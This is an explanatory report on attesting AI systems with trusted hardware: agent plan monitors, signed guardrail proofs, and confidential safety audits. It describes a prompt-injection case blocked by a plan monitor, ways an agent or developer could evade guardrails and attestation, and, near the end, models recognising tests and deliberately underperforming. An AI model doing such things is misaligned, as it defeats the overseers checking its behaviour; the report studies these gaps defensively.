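Sokolov explains that reproducing the output would require the insurer to measure the sampling settings and the state of the random-number generator along with the model. If the generator starts afresh with a known algorithm, its seed is enough. The auditor would also need the same numerical software and hardware, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, for instance, $(1000 + 4) + 4$ gives 1000, since 1004 rounds down each time, but $1000 + (4 + 4)$ gives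 1010. On a busy server, the order can depend on how many other requests the GPU is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, and the rest of the text then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and still got 80 different outputs.

Operators can remove this variation if they control the whole setup. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have recently adopted a method for doing so. In a test on three models described in *CoRun* (2026), 32 prompts gave identical tokens whether they ran alone or together. The test used random sampling with a fixed seed, but each output was at most eight tokens long. In *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs on two machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs matched exactly, but the older A100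 gave slightly different numbers. A third party can therefore reproduce a sampled output if it has the model, the seed, the same software and the same type of GPU, but the hospital is unlikely to have the insurer's model.

An auditing firm with a trusted copy of the model but different hardware can use a statistical check that Karvonen and colleagues developed. At each position, the model gives every possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. The server adds random noise $g_i$, scaled by a temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor with the same seed can generate the same noise. If the auditor's copy prefers token $a$ and the server reported token $b$, the discrepancy is

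$$\delta = (\ell_a + T g_a) - (\ell_b + T g_b).$$

The value of $\delta$ is zero when the tokens match, small when rounding has changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens, and often large when the server has used a different model or seed. The auditor averages $\delta$ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method separated honest runs almost perfectly from runs of a model that had been compressed to 4-bit numbers to save money. The single word "approved" is far too short for this method, so an auditor would have to combine the outputs from many cases.

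### KNOX: every step against a plan

An agent often takes many steps to reach an outcome, and a hospital or regulator may care about each one. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a system that lets regulators examine an agent's behaviour before release without receiving the model's weights. The whole agent runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

Before the agent reads anything from outside, a planning model reads the user's request and lists the exact tool calls the task needs. KNOX adds the applicable regulations, the permitted operating-system calls and the conditions for stopping. A second model carries out the task, and a monitor checks each tool call against the plan before it runs. If a web page contains hidden instructions to email the user's files to a stranger and the model follows them, the monitor blocks the call because it is not in the plan.

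A key that KNOX generates inside the virtual machine signs seven kinds of statement.

| Statement about | What it ties together | What a verifier may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Request, regulations, permitted calls, planned steps | The plan came from the user's request |
| A model call | Model weights, input, output | This model gave this output for this input |
| A check | Proposed action, planned action, rules, decision | The monitor checked the action first, and the tool ran only if it passed |
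| A legal judgement | Description of a disclosure, regulation, judging model, answer | This judging model gave this answer, right or wrong |
| A stop | State of the run, reason, pending action | The pending action did not happen |
| Sub-tasks | Each sub-task and its plan | The planner started exactly these sub-agents |
| The whole run | All steps in order, their structure, the signing key | The record of the run is complete and unaltered |

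The processor signs one quote for the whole run. That quote covers the signing key, and the GPU supplies evidence about the models. The verifier still has to know and trust the measurement of KNOX's software.

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with 400 scenarios, 333 simulated tools and three models as the agent. The monitor blocked every attempted departure from the plan and allowed every planned call, as expected from an exact comparison of hashes. This result does not show that the plans were good. A program can make operating-system calls from inside a tool, where the monitor cannot detect them. In 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of forbidden calls, and adding the operating system's filters raised this to 100%.

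The legal checks were less reliable because they depend on a language model's judgement. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital's agent may send lab results to an insurer for payment, but sending them to a marketing company could break US health-privacy law.

| Agent's model | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
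| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

The checks failed to stop nearly a fifth of the Gemma agent's unlawful disclosures, and the signed record of each would have been valid. The checks and signatures added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the overhead of using protected hardware.

Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the quote does not directly cover the operating-system filters for each request. A verifier can read which filters KNOX should have installed but cannot confirm from the quote that KNOX did so. Duddu and colleagues also exclude attacks by people with physical access to the machine. They suggest that regulators approve an agent if the share of blocked actions is low enough, but none of the seven statements includes a count of abandoned runs, so a developer could shut down the machine whenever a run went badly and submit only the good ones.

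### Institutions that sign the facts

KNOX can show that an agent followed its plan, but not that a patient's prescription is safe or that a doctor's licence is valid. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) leaves the agent's software alone and asks the institutions that know such facts to sign them. The agent can plan freely but cannot carry out designated high-risk actions itself.

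Suppose an agent wants to prescribe a controlled drug. It tells a hub, which returns a random identifier for the request and a list of the evidence required. The agent collects signed statements from the patient-records system, a drug-interaction service and the authority that licenses prescribers. Each contains the signer's name, the identifier, an expiry time and the facts. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed policy, which might require that the patient is an adult and the interaction check is clear. If everything passes, the hub either carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. The hub records the decision in a log that others can check, and its signed receipt can serve as evidence for a later action.

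A verifier can conclude that each institution signed these facts for this request and that the policy permits the action given those facts. It does not learn which model the agent used, and it has to trust that the facts each institution signed are correct. A licence could also be revoked between the check and the prescription, which is why the statements expire. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent could still pursue a harmful goal through a series of individually permitted actions. The paper presents a proof-of-concept program but no measured results.

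The prescribing example also has a gap that the paper does not discuss. The interaction service's signed statement includes the request's identifier but not the drug or the patient. Unless the service looks up the request at the hub, the agent could ask it about a harmless drug and use the answer to prescribe a dangerous one. The service should therefore include both the drug and the patient in the statement it signs, and the hub should compare them with the prescription before it acts.

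## Proving that an agent's guardrail ran

A hub can check the facts behind a prescription, but many agents only answer questions, and no institution can sign a statement that an answer will be harmless. Developers therefore often add a guardrail, a separate program that examines the agent's inputs, tool calls or answers and blocks those that break a rule or that a classifier model judges unsafe. Users usually cannot tell whether the guardrail is running.

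Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* illustrates the problem with a fictional company, ALICE, that advertises its investment adviser as fact-checked. The developer has switched off the fact checker and told the adviser to encourage people to buy ALICE stock, but users see only the "fact-checked" label and the advice.

ALICE could publish the whole agent for inspection, but developers often want to keep their prompts secret. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the developer publish only the guardrail and prove that it ran.

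### A private agent in a public wrapper

The public part is a wrapper program $f$, which contains an open-source guardrail $g$ and its settings. The private agent runs inside the wrapper, and its inputs, tool calls and answers all go through the guardrail. Suppose the insurer uses this design for an agent that answers patients' questions:

1. The insurer loads the wrapper into a TEE, which records the measurement $m$, a hash of the wrapper's code.
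2. The insurer then loads its agent as a secret input. Because the agent arrives after the measurement, $m$ reveals nothing about it.
3. A patient sends a question $x$. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail and obtains a response $r$.
4. The wrapper computes the commitment $d = H(x, r)$ and asks the TEE for a signed document. In simplified form, with $t$ as the time of signing, the document is

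$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{TEE}},\ m \,\|\, d \,\|\, t).$$

5. The patient receives $r$ and $\sigma$ and can check them offline. The patient's software verifies the signature against the TEE provider's root certificate, compares $m$ with the expected value for the public wrapper, and hashes $x$ and $r$ to see whether the result equals $d$.

If all three comparisons succeed, the patient knows that the TEE loaded the public wrapper and that something inside the TEE submitted this question and response for signing. Before the patient can conclude that the response passed the guardrail, somebody must also have read the wrapper's source code and confirmed that only checked responses can reach the signing step, which is why the guardrail has to be public.

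### The prototype

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that plans tasks, uses tools and answers messages on services such as Telegram. They ran it in a Nitro Enclave, a locked-down virtual machine that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, isolates from the rest of a customer's server. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an external API. OpenClaw could reach a language model only through a proxy inside the enclave, and the guardrail was part of that proxy.

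The experiments used two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, labels messages safe or unsafe. Loki extracts factual claims from an answer and searches the web for evidence about them.

To test the verification, Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering:

| Tampering | What exposed it | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a line of the guardrail's code | The measurement did not match | 10 of 10 |
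| Changing a random byte of the signed document | The signature was invalid | 100 of 100 |
| Changing the response shown to the user | The hash did not match | 100 of 100 |

These results confirm that the prototype uses its hashes and signatures correctly. None of the trials put a hostile agent inside the enclave.

The enclave made the system somewhat slower:

| Step | In the enclave | Ordinary server | Extra time |
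|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Writing the response in the Llama Guard test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Writing the response in the Loki test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |
| Producing the signed document | 98 ms | None | |
| Checking the document | 5 ms | None | |

Jin and colleagues attribute the extra time to encryption and network proxies. The percentages are rough, because response times inside the enclave had a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds in the Llama Guard test. With Llama Guard, a user waits about one second longer in total, which is tolerable in a chat.

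The enclave needs a server with enough memory for the whole guardrail system, including its own Linux kernel. The server in the test cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. That is 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw, which costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month. The difference might matter to a hobbyist but would hardly affect an insurer.

### What the signed document covers

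In the Telegram demonstration, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token and wants the answer attested. The agent advises against it and adds a short summary of the attestation. The user then sends a command and receives the full document.

The demonstration commits only to the response, $d = H(r)$, so a signed "no" could belong to a different question. The wrapper should include the question too. The format in AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* includes a timestamp and an optional nonce, which a user could check to rule out old answers.

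The agent also states in its summary that the document contains the exact response above, but in the paper's transcript the wording differs. The chat message reads "You should not put the entire $20,000", while the response in the document begins "No. Do not put the whole". The agent writes the attested version separately when it requests the document. Both versions go through the guardrail, so the discrepancy is harmless here, but a user should rely only on the wording in the document.

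Each proof covers one response. The developer controls the bot's account, so it could send requests that ask for proof to the enclave and answer all others with an unguarded agent. Users therefore need a proof for every answer they intend to act on.

Verifiers also need to compare the right measurements. A Nitro attestation document contains several, and Sahara AI tells users to check PCR2. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR2 covers the application but not the Linux kernel or the startup files, which are in PCR1. A developer could run the published application on a modified kernel that alters the guardrail in memory, and PCR2 would still match. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends checking PCR1 and PCR2 together with PCR0, which covers the whole image.

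### From "the guardrail ran" to "the answer is safe"

Even a correct proof says little about safety if the guardrail often makes mistakes. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the guardrail flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe. For unsafe content, recall was 0.54 and precision was 0.59. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

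$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.54}{0.59 + 0.54} \approx 0.56.$$

If the guardrail receives 100 unsafe messages, it flags 54 and passes 46. Since 59% of the messages it flags are unsafe, it also flags about 38 safe ones. It passed 89% of safe messages in the test, so those 38 are 11% of roughly 341 safe messages.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| Safe | 38 | 303 | 341 |

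Each of the 349 messages that passed the guardrail could have a valid proof that it ran, but 46 of them (13%) are unsafe. Without the guardrail, 23% of the messages let through would have been unsafe.

The same figures show how much a proof should change a user's opinion when unsafe messages are rarer. Passing the guardrail multiplies the odds that a message is unsafe by

$$\frac{1 - 0.54}{0.89} \approx 0.52.$$

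If 1% of an agent's answers are unsafe, about 0.52% of those that pass the guardrail will be unsafe, provided it makes errors at the same rates as in the test. Attestation can make the user almost certain that the guardrail ran, but it cannot lower that factor of 0.52. A developer can also tune an agent to pass a public guardrail, and error rates measured on ordinary conversations would then no longer apply.

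Llama Guard 3 is not the best guardrail available. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score of 54% for it on ToxicChat requests, compared with 83% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Gen. But scores depend heavily on the test, and in the same study Llama Guard 3 reached 99% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing models. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports a different comparison on ToxicChat, in which Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.30 and the best of 15 guardrails scored 0.61. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes ToxicChat's original labels as noisy, so some of the guardrails' apparent errors may be labelling errors.

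A guardrail's score also depends on its settings. Qwen3Guard-Gen has an intermediate label for controversial content, and its ToxicChat score fell from 83% to 69% when Liu and colleagues counted that label as unsafe. A user who wants to rely on a published score therefore needs a measurement that covers the settings, which is why Jin and colleagues put them in the wrapper.

Loki, the factuality guardrail, flagged 81% of the non-factual examples but also 39% of the factual ones, so a developer who blocked everything it flagged would also block many factual answers.

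Proof that a guardrail ran is much more informative if the guardrail enforces an exact rule. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that guardrails based on language models cannot guarantee that an agent will never break a requirement, and favours symbolic guardrails, which enforce explicit rules in ordinary code. Suppose the insurer's wrapper blocks any payment above $500. If the code is correct and the agent can pay only through the wrapper, proof that the check ran is also proof that the agent made no payment above $500, but it does not show that smaller payments were justified.

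### Agent code that nobody measured

The insurer loads its private agent after the TEE has measured the wrapper. If the agent consists only of prompts, it can influence what the language model writes, but the result still has to pass the guardrail. But an agent that can run commands inside the enclave could rewrite the guardrail in memory, or send its own text directly to the attestation server, which requests signed documents. AWS would then sign a document with the expected measurement, because the wrapper's code was unaltered when the enclave started.

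Jin's *ClawGuard*, Sahara AI's announcement of the prototype, says the assurance holds only if arbitrary commands cannot be executed inside the enclave, and lists stronger limits on execution as future work. This is a serious restriction, since OpenClaw agents are useful largely because they can run tools. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing the developer to add only prompts and other material that cannot execute. They also want the wrapper to be free of vulnerabilities that an agent could exploit.

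A developer who needs private code could confine it with McCann's import whitelist, so that the code could only submit requests to the wrapper. Another option is stronger isolation between the agent and the software that checks it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a platform that isolates agents, models and user data in nested protected environments and enforces policies on what agents do. Omega's users must trust this isolation, but they don't have to assume that the agent contains no code.

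A system could also attest to an agent's behaviour after startup. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its authorised job. This attestation could expose an agent that had started interfering with its wrapper, if the monitor could observe the interference and the agent could not access the monitor.

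### Trust in AWS and in outside services

The developer rents the server, so the enclave has to protect the wrapper from the developer. AWS provides that protection. Its hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines, measures the enclave, and AWS signs the measurement. Trail of Bits concludes that users must trust AWS completely, because it owns both the signing key and the infrastructure. With Intel's SGX on a rented server, Intel controls the signing key but the cloud provider controls the machine. AWS also holds the servers, so users depend on it to prevent physical attacks.

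Some of the software inside the image comes from AWS too. A user can rebuild the image from public files and get the expected measurement, but some of those files are ready-made AWS components. In 2024, Trail of Bits compared the startup program and a driver on an AWS server with versions built from AWS's published source code, and the hashes did not match. The firm found no evidence of tampering, but users would have to investigate the differences or trust the ready-made files.

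The prototype also depends on services outside the enclave, including for its guardrail model, Llama Guard 3, which it called through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to model providers. The measurement covers the code that sends a message to OpenRouter and acts on the verdict, but not the model that produces the verdict. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can check the service's TLS certificate to confirm it has reached the genuine interface. This check does not show which model answered.

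*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that advertise one model and serve another, such as a smaller version. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), substitution is hardest to detect when it affects only a small share of requests, though even that saves the provider money. Detecting the substitution of a guard model is especially difficult because guard models give such short answers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3's answers averaged about three tokens, far too few for Karvonen and colleagues' statistical check.

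In the tested set-up, the proof shows that the wrapper requested Llama Guard's verdict from OpenRouter and followed whatever came back. Sahara AI's *Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe* states that this is not proof of safety. It also says the system makes it impossible to swap the guardrail for a weaker version, but that is true only of the code inside the enclave.

The insurer could avoid this dependence by running the guard model in the enclave as well. Llama Guard 3 would barely fit, because its 8 billion parameters take about 16 GB at two bytes each, roughly all the memory of the server in the test. Oblakov and colleagues' guardrail has 0.6 billion parameters and would need little more than 1 GB. It scored 0.51 on ToxicChat in their comparison, well above Llama Guard 3. A larger guard model could run on a GPU with its own attestation, as the models in KNOX do.

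GPT-5.1 would still run outside the enclave. If its provider substituted another model, the answers might get worse, but they would still go through the guardrail. Privacy is a more immediate concern for patients, because their questions leave the enclave for the model services, and Jin and colleagues do not try to hide questions or answers from the developer.

### Who certifies the guardrail

Jin and colleagues want users to insist on proofs for guardrails and wrappers that the community recognises as best practice. Most users cannot judge a guardrail from its code, so they would rely on research, shared benchmarks and the results of attempts to break it. This remedy is sensible, but it again requires a certifier to decide which guardrails are good enough and to publish the measurements that users should accept.

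Sahara AI, the developer, currently publishes the expected measurement for its own demonstration. Anyone can use that value to confirm that the enclave runs the code Sahara AI named, but they need another source to find out whether the guardrail works well.

Several organisations could take on the role. MLCommons (2026), an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, announced an assurance programme backed by companies including KPMG, Google and Microsoft, with official tests and a simple risk label. The label is meant for AI models and systems, so MLCommons would have to adapt it for a guardrail that developers attach to many different agents. NSS Labs, a security testing company, is launching an evaluation programme specifically for guardrail products, which it says nobody has yet validated through standardised independent testing.

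Independence may be a problem. NSS Labs' white paper on guardrail testing had support from F5, AWS and Microsoft, all of which sell AI security products (Knowles, 2026, *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*). AWS also signs the documents in Jin and colleagues' prototype, so a user of that prototype who relied on an NSS Labs assessment would have less independent evidence than the names NSS Labs and AWS suggest. Government standards might eventually help. NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on securing AI agents in March 2026 (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026, *Securing AI Agent Systems*).

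The certifier should sign a statement that identifies the guardrail's code, model and settings, and gives its error rates on named tests. The statement should expire, because people will keep finding new ways past a public guardrail. The certifier must also connect the version it tested to the measurement the TEE reports, either by issuing a reference value for each build or by letting someone else vouch for the builds. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same image, any user can check that connection without relying on the developer.

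## Proving which safety tests a deployed model took

Anyone can test a public guardrail and publish its error rates alongside its measurement. Language models are harder to test because the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. If either sends its file to the other, the recipient can copy it. Even after an honest test, a user can't tell whether the model answering today is the one the auditor tested.

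Suppose the insurer's coverage workflow consults a language model from an outside developer, and the hospital wants to know how that model did in an independent safety test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in a TEE that neither the developer nor the auditor can see inside, and attaching the result to every later reply from the model.

### Three protocols

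Each protocol starts a TEE from a public software image. The TEE generates a key pair and puts the public key in a quote. Anyone sending a secret file checks the quote against the public image, then encrypts the file so that only this TEE can read it.

1. In the prepare protocol, which is optional, the developer sends the full model $M$. The TEE makes a smaller copy $M_q$ by storing each weight with fewer bits, which engineers call quantisation. This helps if the TEE that will run the test has too little memory for $M$.
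2. In the audit protocol, the developer sends $M_q$ and the auditor sends the audit code $AC$ and the audit data $AD$. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, publishes a single overall result $R$ and shuts down.
3. In the inference protocol, a new TEE downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. The developer loads the model, and the TEE stops if the model's hash doesn't match. The hospital then sends an encrypted prompt $p$ and receives the reply $x$ with a signed statement.

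| Protocol | What the signature covers | What the hospital may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | $H(M)$, $H(M_q)$ | The public software made this copy from this original |
| Audit | $H(M_q)$, $H(AC+AD)$, $R$ | This copy got this result in this test |
| Inference | $H(M)$, $p$, $x$, $R$ | This model gave this reply to this prompt |

The prepare and audit attestations go into a transparency log, so the hospital can work backwards from a reply. If the reply's signature covers a model with hash `7b1e`, the hospital looks up `7b1e` and finds a prepare statement that links it to the copy `c40d`. It then looks up `c40d` and finds the audit result. If the developer serves the compressed copy itself, the hospital can skip the prepare statement. If the model gives dangerous advice, the hospital can show the signed prompt and reply to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

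The hospital sees only a hash of the test, so it cannot tell whether the test was just five easy questions. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the code and data beforehand, so the hospital relies on the regulator's judgement of the test.

The developer can't inspect the audit code either. Hostile code might try to copy the weights into the result, so the public image has to limit the size of $R$. A three-digit score can carry about 10 bits, while an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight contains 32 billion bits.

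The table follows the paper's text, in which the audit attestation binds $R$, but the signing call in the pseudocode includes the hashes of the model and the test and not $R$. An implementation that followed the pseudocode would let someone publish a false score next to a genuine attestation. Adding $R$ to the signed data would fix this. Schnabl and colleagues also note that a real system would need protection against replayed messages and a way to replace keys, both of which their listings omit.

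### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in an AWS Nitro Enclave. The enclave had no GPU and little memory, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; XSum, which asks for short summaries of news articles; and ToxicChat. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary servers and the uncompressed model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

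| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. In the table, however, 21.7 is the ratio between the ordinary four-core server and the GPU, and the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU (roughly 2.2 × 21.7). Most of the extra cost therefore comes from not using a GPU, and only a factor of about two comes from the enclave.

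The 7.5-percentage-point gap on MMLU may exaggerate the harm from compression. The scoring program could not read some of the compressed model's answers, and the model's accuracy rises to 57.4% if those are left out. The paper also gives a figure of 54.6% for the GPU without explaining how it relates to 58.9%. If 58.9% excludes unreadable answers too, the like-for-like gap is only 1.5 points. In a separate test outside the enclave, which counted only readable answers, the 4-bit model scored 56.2% and an 8-bit version 57.5%.

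### The same test on protected GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a production system on GPUs with built-in TEE support might reduce the overhead to a factor of five. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a much smaller overhead for Mistral-7B, a model of similar size to Llama-3.1-8B, on a single H100. The GPU produced 1,239 tokens per second with protection on and 1,459 without it, a loss of 15%. (The paper reports 17.7% because it divides by the smaller number.) Those totals combine many simultaneous requests. Each request received about 25 tokens per second, about 14 times the enclave's rate.

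Schnabl and colleagues also wrote that protected GPUs could not work together, which would have ruled out the largest models. This is no longer true. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a 229-billion-parameter model across four GPUs and lost about 1.5% of its speed with carefully configured software, though some standard configurations lost 30–40%. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured losses of 13–27% on a newer GPU and traced them mainly to the encrypted path between the processor and the GPU. Changes to the serving software recovered much of the loss.

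The speed measurements don't establish that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed it does, and Wang and colleagues took theirs with Secure Boot, which checks startup software, switched off. Yin and Wang found that in a system with several GPUs, a customer cannot yet use attestation to verify the software that manages the links between the GPUs, or the routes that software has set up.

These improvements have made it practical to test secret models. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot in which staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic helped test an open model on an H100, as a stand-in for Anthropic's own model. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with its proprietary Gemini model in which the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind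 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the prompts came from unpublished sets belonging to MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute. The pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators needed the TEE to protect their prompts from Google.

An auditor who can't see the model may struggle to write working test code, so *Double Blind Evals* (2026) gives the auditor a mock interface to develop against before both parties send their encrypted files to the enclave. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

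### Attesting other properties

A test score is one of many facts about a model that a TEE can sign. In property attestation, the verifier asks whether a machine, a model or a dataset has some property, and a trusted authority supplies the corresponding reference values. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) applied this to machine learning in *Laminator*. They ran small classifiers in Intel's SGX and produced signed statements about the classifiers' training data, training process, accuracy and individual outputs.

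To attest a model's accuracy, Laminator signs the hash of the model, the hash of the test data and the score. A verifier with this and a signed output still doesn't know whether the test data were suitable, so the design also accepts certificates about the dataset from outside organisations. The hospital could then combine three statements: this model produced this answer, it scored 81% on this dataset, and experts consider the dataset suitable. The TEE can sign the first two, but the third depends on the experts.

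*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to large language models on an Intel TDX machine with an H100. It defines each property by an operation, its inputs and its outputs. For a test, the signed data include the hashes of the model, the test set, the score and the tokeniser. For quantisation, the data also identify the compression method and its settings.

Very large datasets need a different kind of hash. They don't fit in protected memory, so the TEE reads records from an untrusted disk, often in random order, and the disk's owner could change a record between two reads. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the TEE uses it and multiplies the hashes together:

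$$\mathrm{MSH} = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q,$$

where $d_i$ is record number $i$ and $q$ is a large prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product. With $q = 11$ and record hashes of 3, 5 and 7, the result is 6 in any order, but if someone changes the record that hashes to 5 into one that hashes to 4, the result becomes 7. Including $i$ in each hash exposes an attacker who swaps two records.

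An attested run of MMLU on the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B took 7.93 minutes, compared with 7.73 minutes on the same protected machine without PAL\*M's measurements. A developer with a model of this size no longer needs the prepare protocol, because the auditor can test the model that users will get.

Signing individual replies is slower if the TEE hashes the whole model every time. Hashing Llama's 15 GB took about 27 seconds, so a run with one prompt took 43 seconds instead of 15. In a session of 50 prompts, the TEE hashed the model once, and the total rose only from 227 to 256 seconds.

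As with KNOX, a dishonest developer could discard bad runs and submit only a good one. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, the same compressed model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU in three different set-ups, and they attribute the differences to random sampling. With a pass mark of 52%, only the second run would have passed. For individual replies, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers either publish short-lived nonces, which leave less time for retries, or require evidence covering the whole conversation. For a test, the auditor could issue one nonce per attempt and treat a missing result as a failure.

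Chantasantitam and colleagues used a program called Tamarin to prove that, under their protocol, an attacker who controls the host can't get a verifier to accept altered inputs or outputs. The proof assumes that the hardware works and nobody attacks it physically. The formal model represents the test as an arbitrary function, so the proof holds even if the test is useless.

### A manifest published in advance

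*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency keeps the model and the scoring rubric secret because applicants who knew them could tailor their proposals to score well. But a rejected applicant may suspect that the agency used a different rubric from the one it had approved.

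Bicakci proposes that the agency sign a manifest when it adopts its policy, before any evaluation begins. The manifest contains the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and serving software, and the agency publishes it in a transparency log. The agency therefore can't change the rubric after reading the proposals and pretend it had always used the new one.

An evaluation then proceeds as follows:

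1. The agency hashes the applicant's original file. A program removes hidden text and other material that could carry instructions to the model, and records anything suspicious.
2. A TEE loads the model, rubric and prompt template, and an independent verifier compares its measurement with the manifest.
3. The model scores the cleaned text and explains its scores.
4. The TEE signs a bundle that contains the output, a timestamp, the measurement, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned text and the model's full input.
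5. A human panel reads the proposal and the model's report, and makes the decision.

An appeal board can use the bundle to check that the approved configuration scored this applicant's file and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. The cleaning program runs outside the TEE, so a dishonest employee could delete a good paragraph while cleaning the file. To detect this, the board has to clean the original file again and compare the hashes. The bundle also doesn't show how many times the agency ran the evaluation. If the scores vary from run to run, the agency could keep the scores it prefers unless the rules allow only one run per proposal.

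Bicakci doesn't report a prototype, and states explicitly that attestation can't show that the model is unbiased or that the rubric rewards good science. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own manifest, and would prefer a regulator or a group of independent organisations to hold it.

The same idea would strengthen a safety audit. A regulator could publish the hash of the test and the pass mark before a developer submits a model, so that nobody could choose an easier test after seeing the results.

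### From a test score to later behaviour

Even with all of this in place, a score describes how a model answered a limited number of prompts. The compressed Llama model gave 12 toxic replies to 500 prompts in the enclave, so the 95% confidence interval for its true rate on prompts of this kind is about 1.4% to 4.2%. If a model fails on only one prompt in 10,000, the chance that a 500-prompt test finds no failures is $0.9999^{500}$, or about 95%. At that rate, a service that answers a million such prompts a day would have about 100 failures.

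The developer may also deploy a different version from the one tested. Schnabl and colleagues intend the prepare protocol to let a developer serve the full model based on an audit of its compressed copy. They tested this approximation by comparing 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit copies, which gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500. The totals are similar, but the copies may have failed on different prompts, and 500 prompts are too few to rule out a meaningful difference. The prepare attestation shows how the developer made the copy, but it can't show that the copy behaves like the original. If the full model fits on a protected GPU, it is better to test that model.

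Identical weights can also behave differently when given different instructions. The insurer's application might add instructions that the auditor never tried, such as "be brief and discourage appeals". A hash of the weights doesn't cover those instructions, which is a good reason to include the prompt template in the manifest, as Bicakci does.

More troubling, the model may recognise the test. Schnabl and colleagues' MMLU prompt ends by demanding, in capital letters, only A, B, C or D, which few patients would write. A developer could train a model to behave especially well when it sees such prompts. Schnabl and colleagues also cite research by van der Weij and colleagues showing that language models can deliberately underperform in evaluations, so a test for dangerous abilities could miss them. Keeping the questions secret stops the developer from training on them, but the model could still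 recognise a test when it reads them. Attestation can't detect this because the same weights, with the same hash, produce the behaviour in both the test and deployment.

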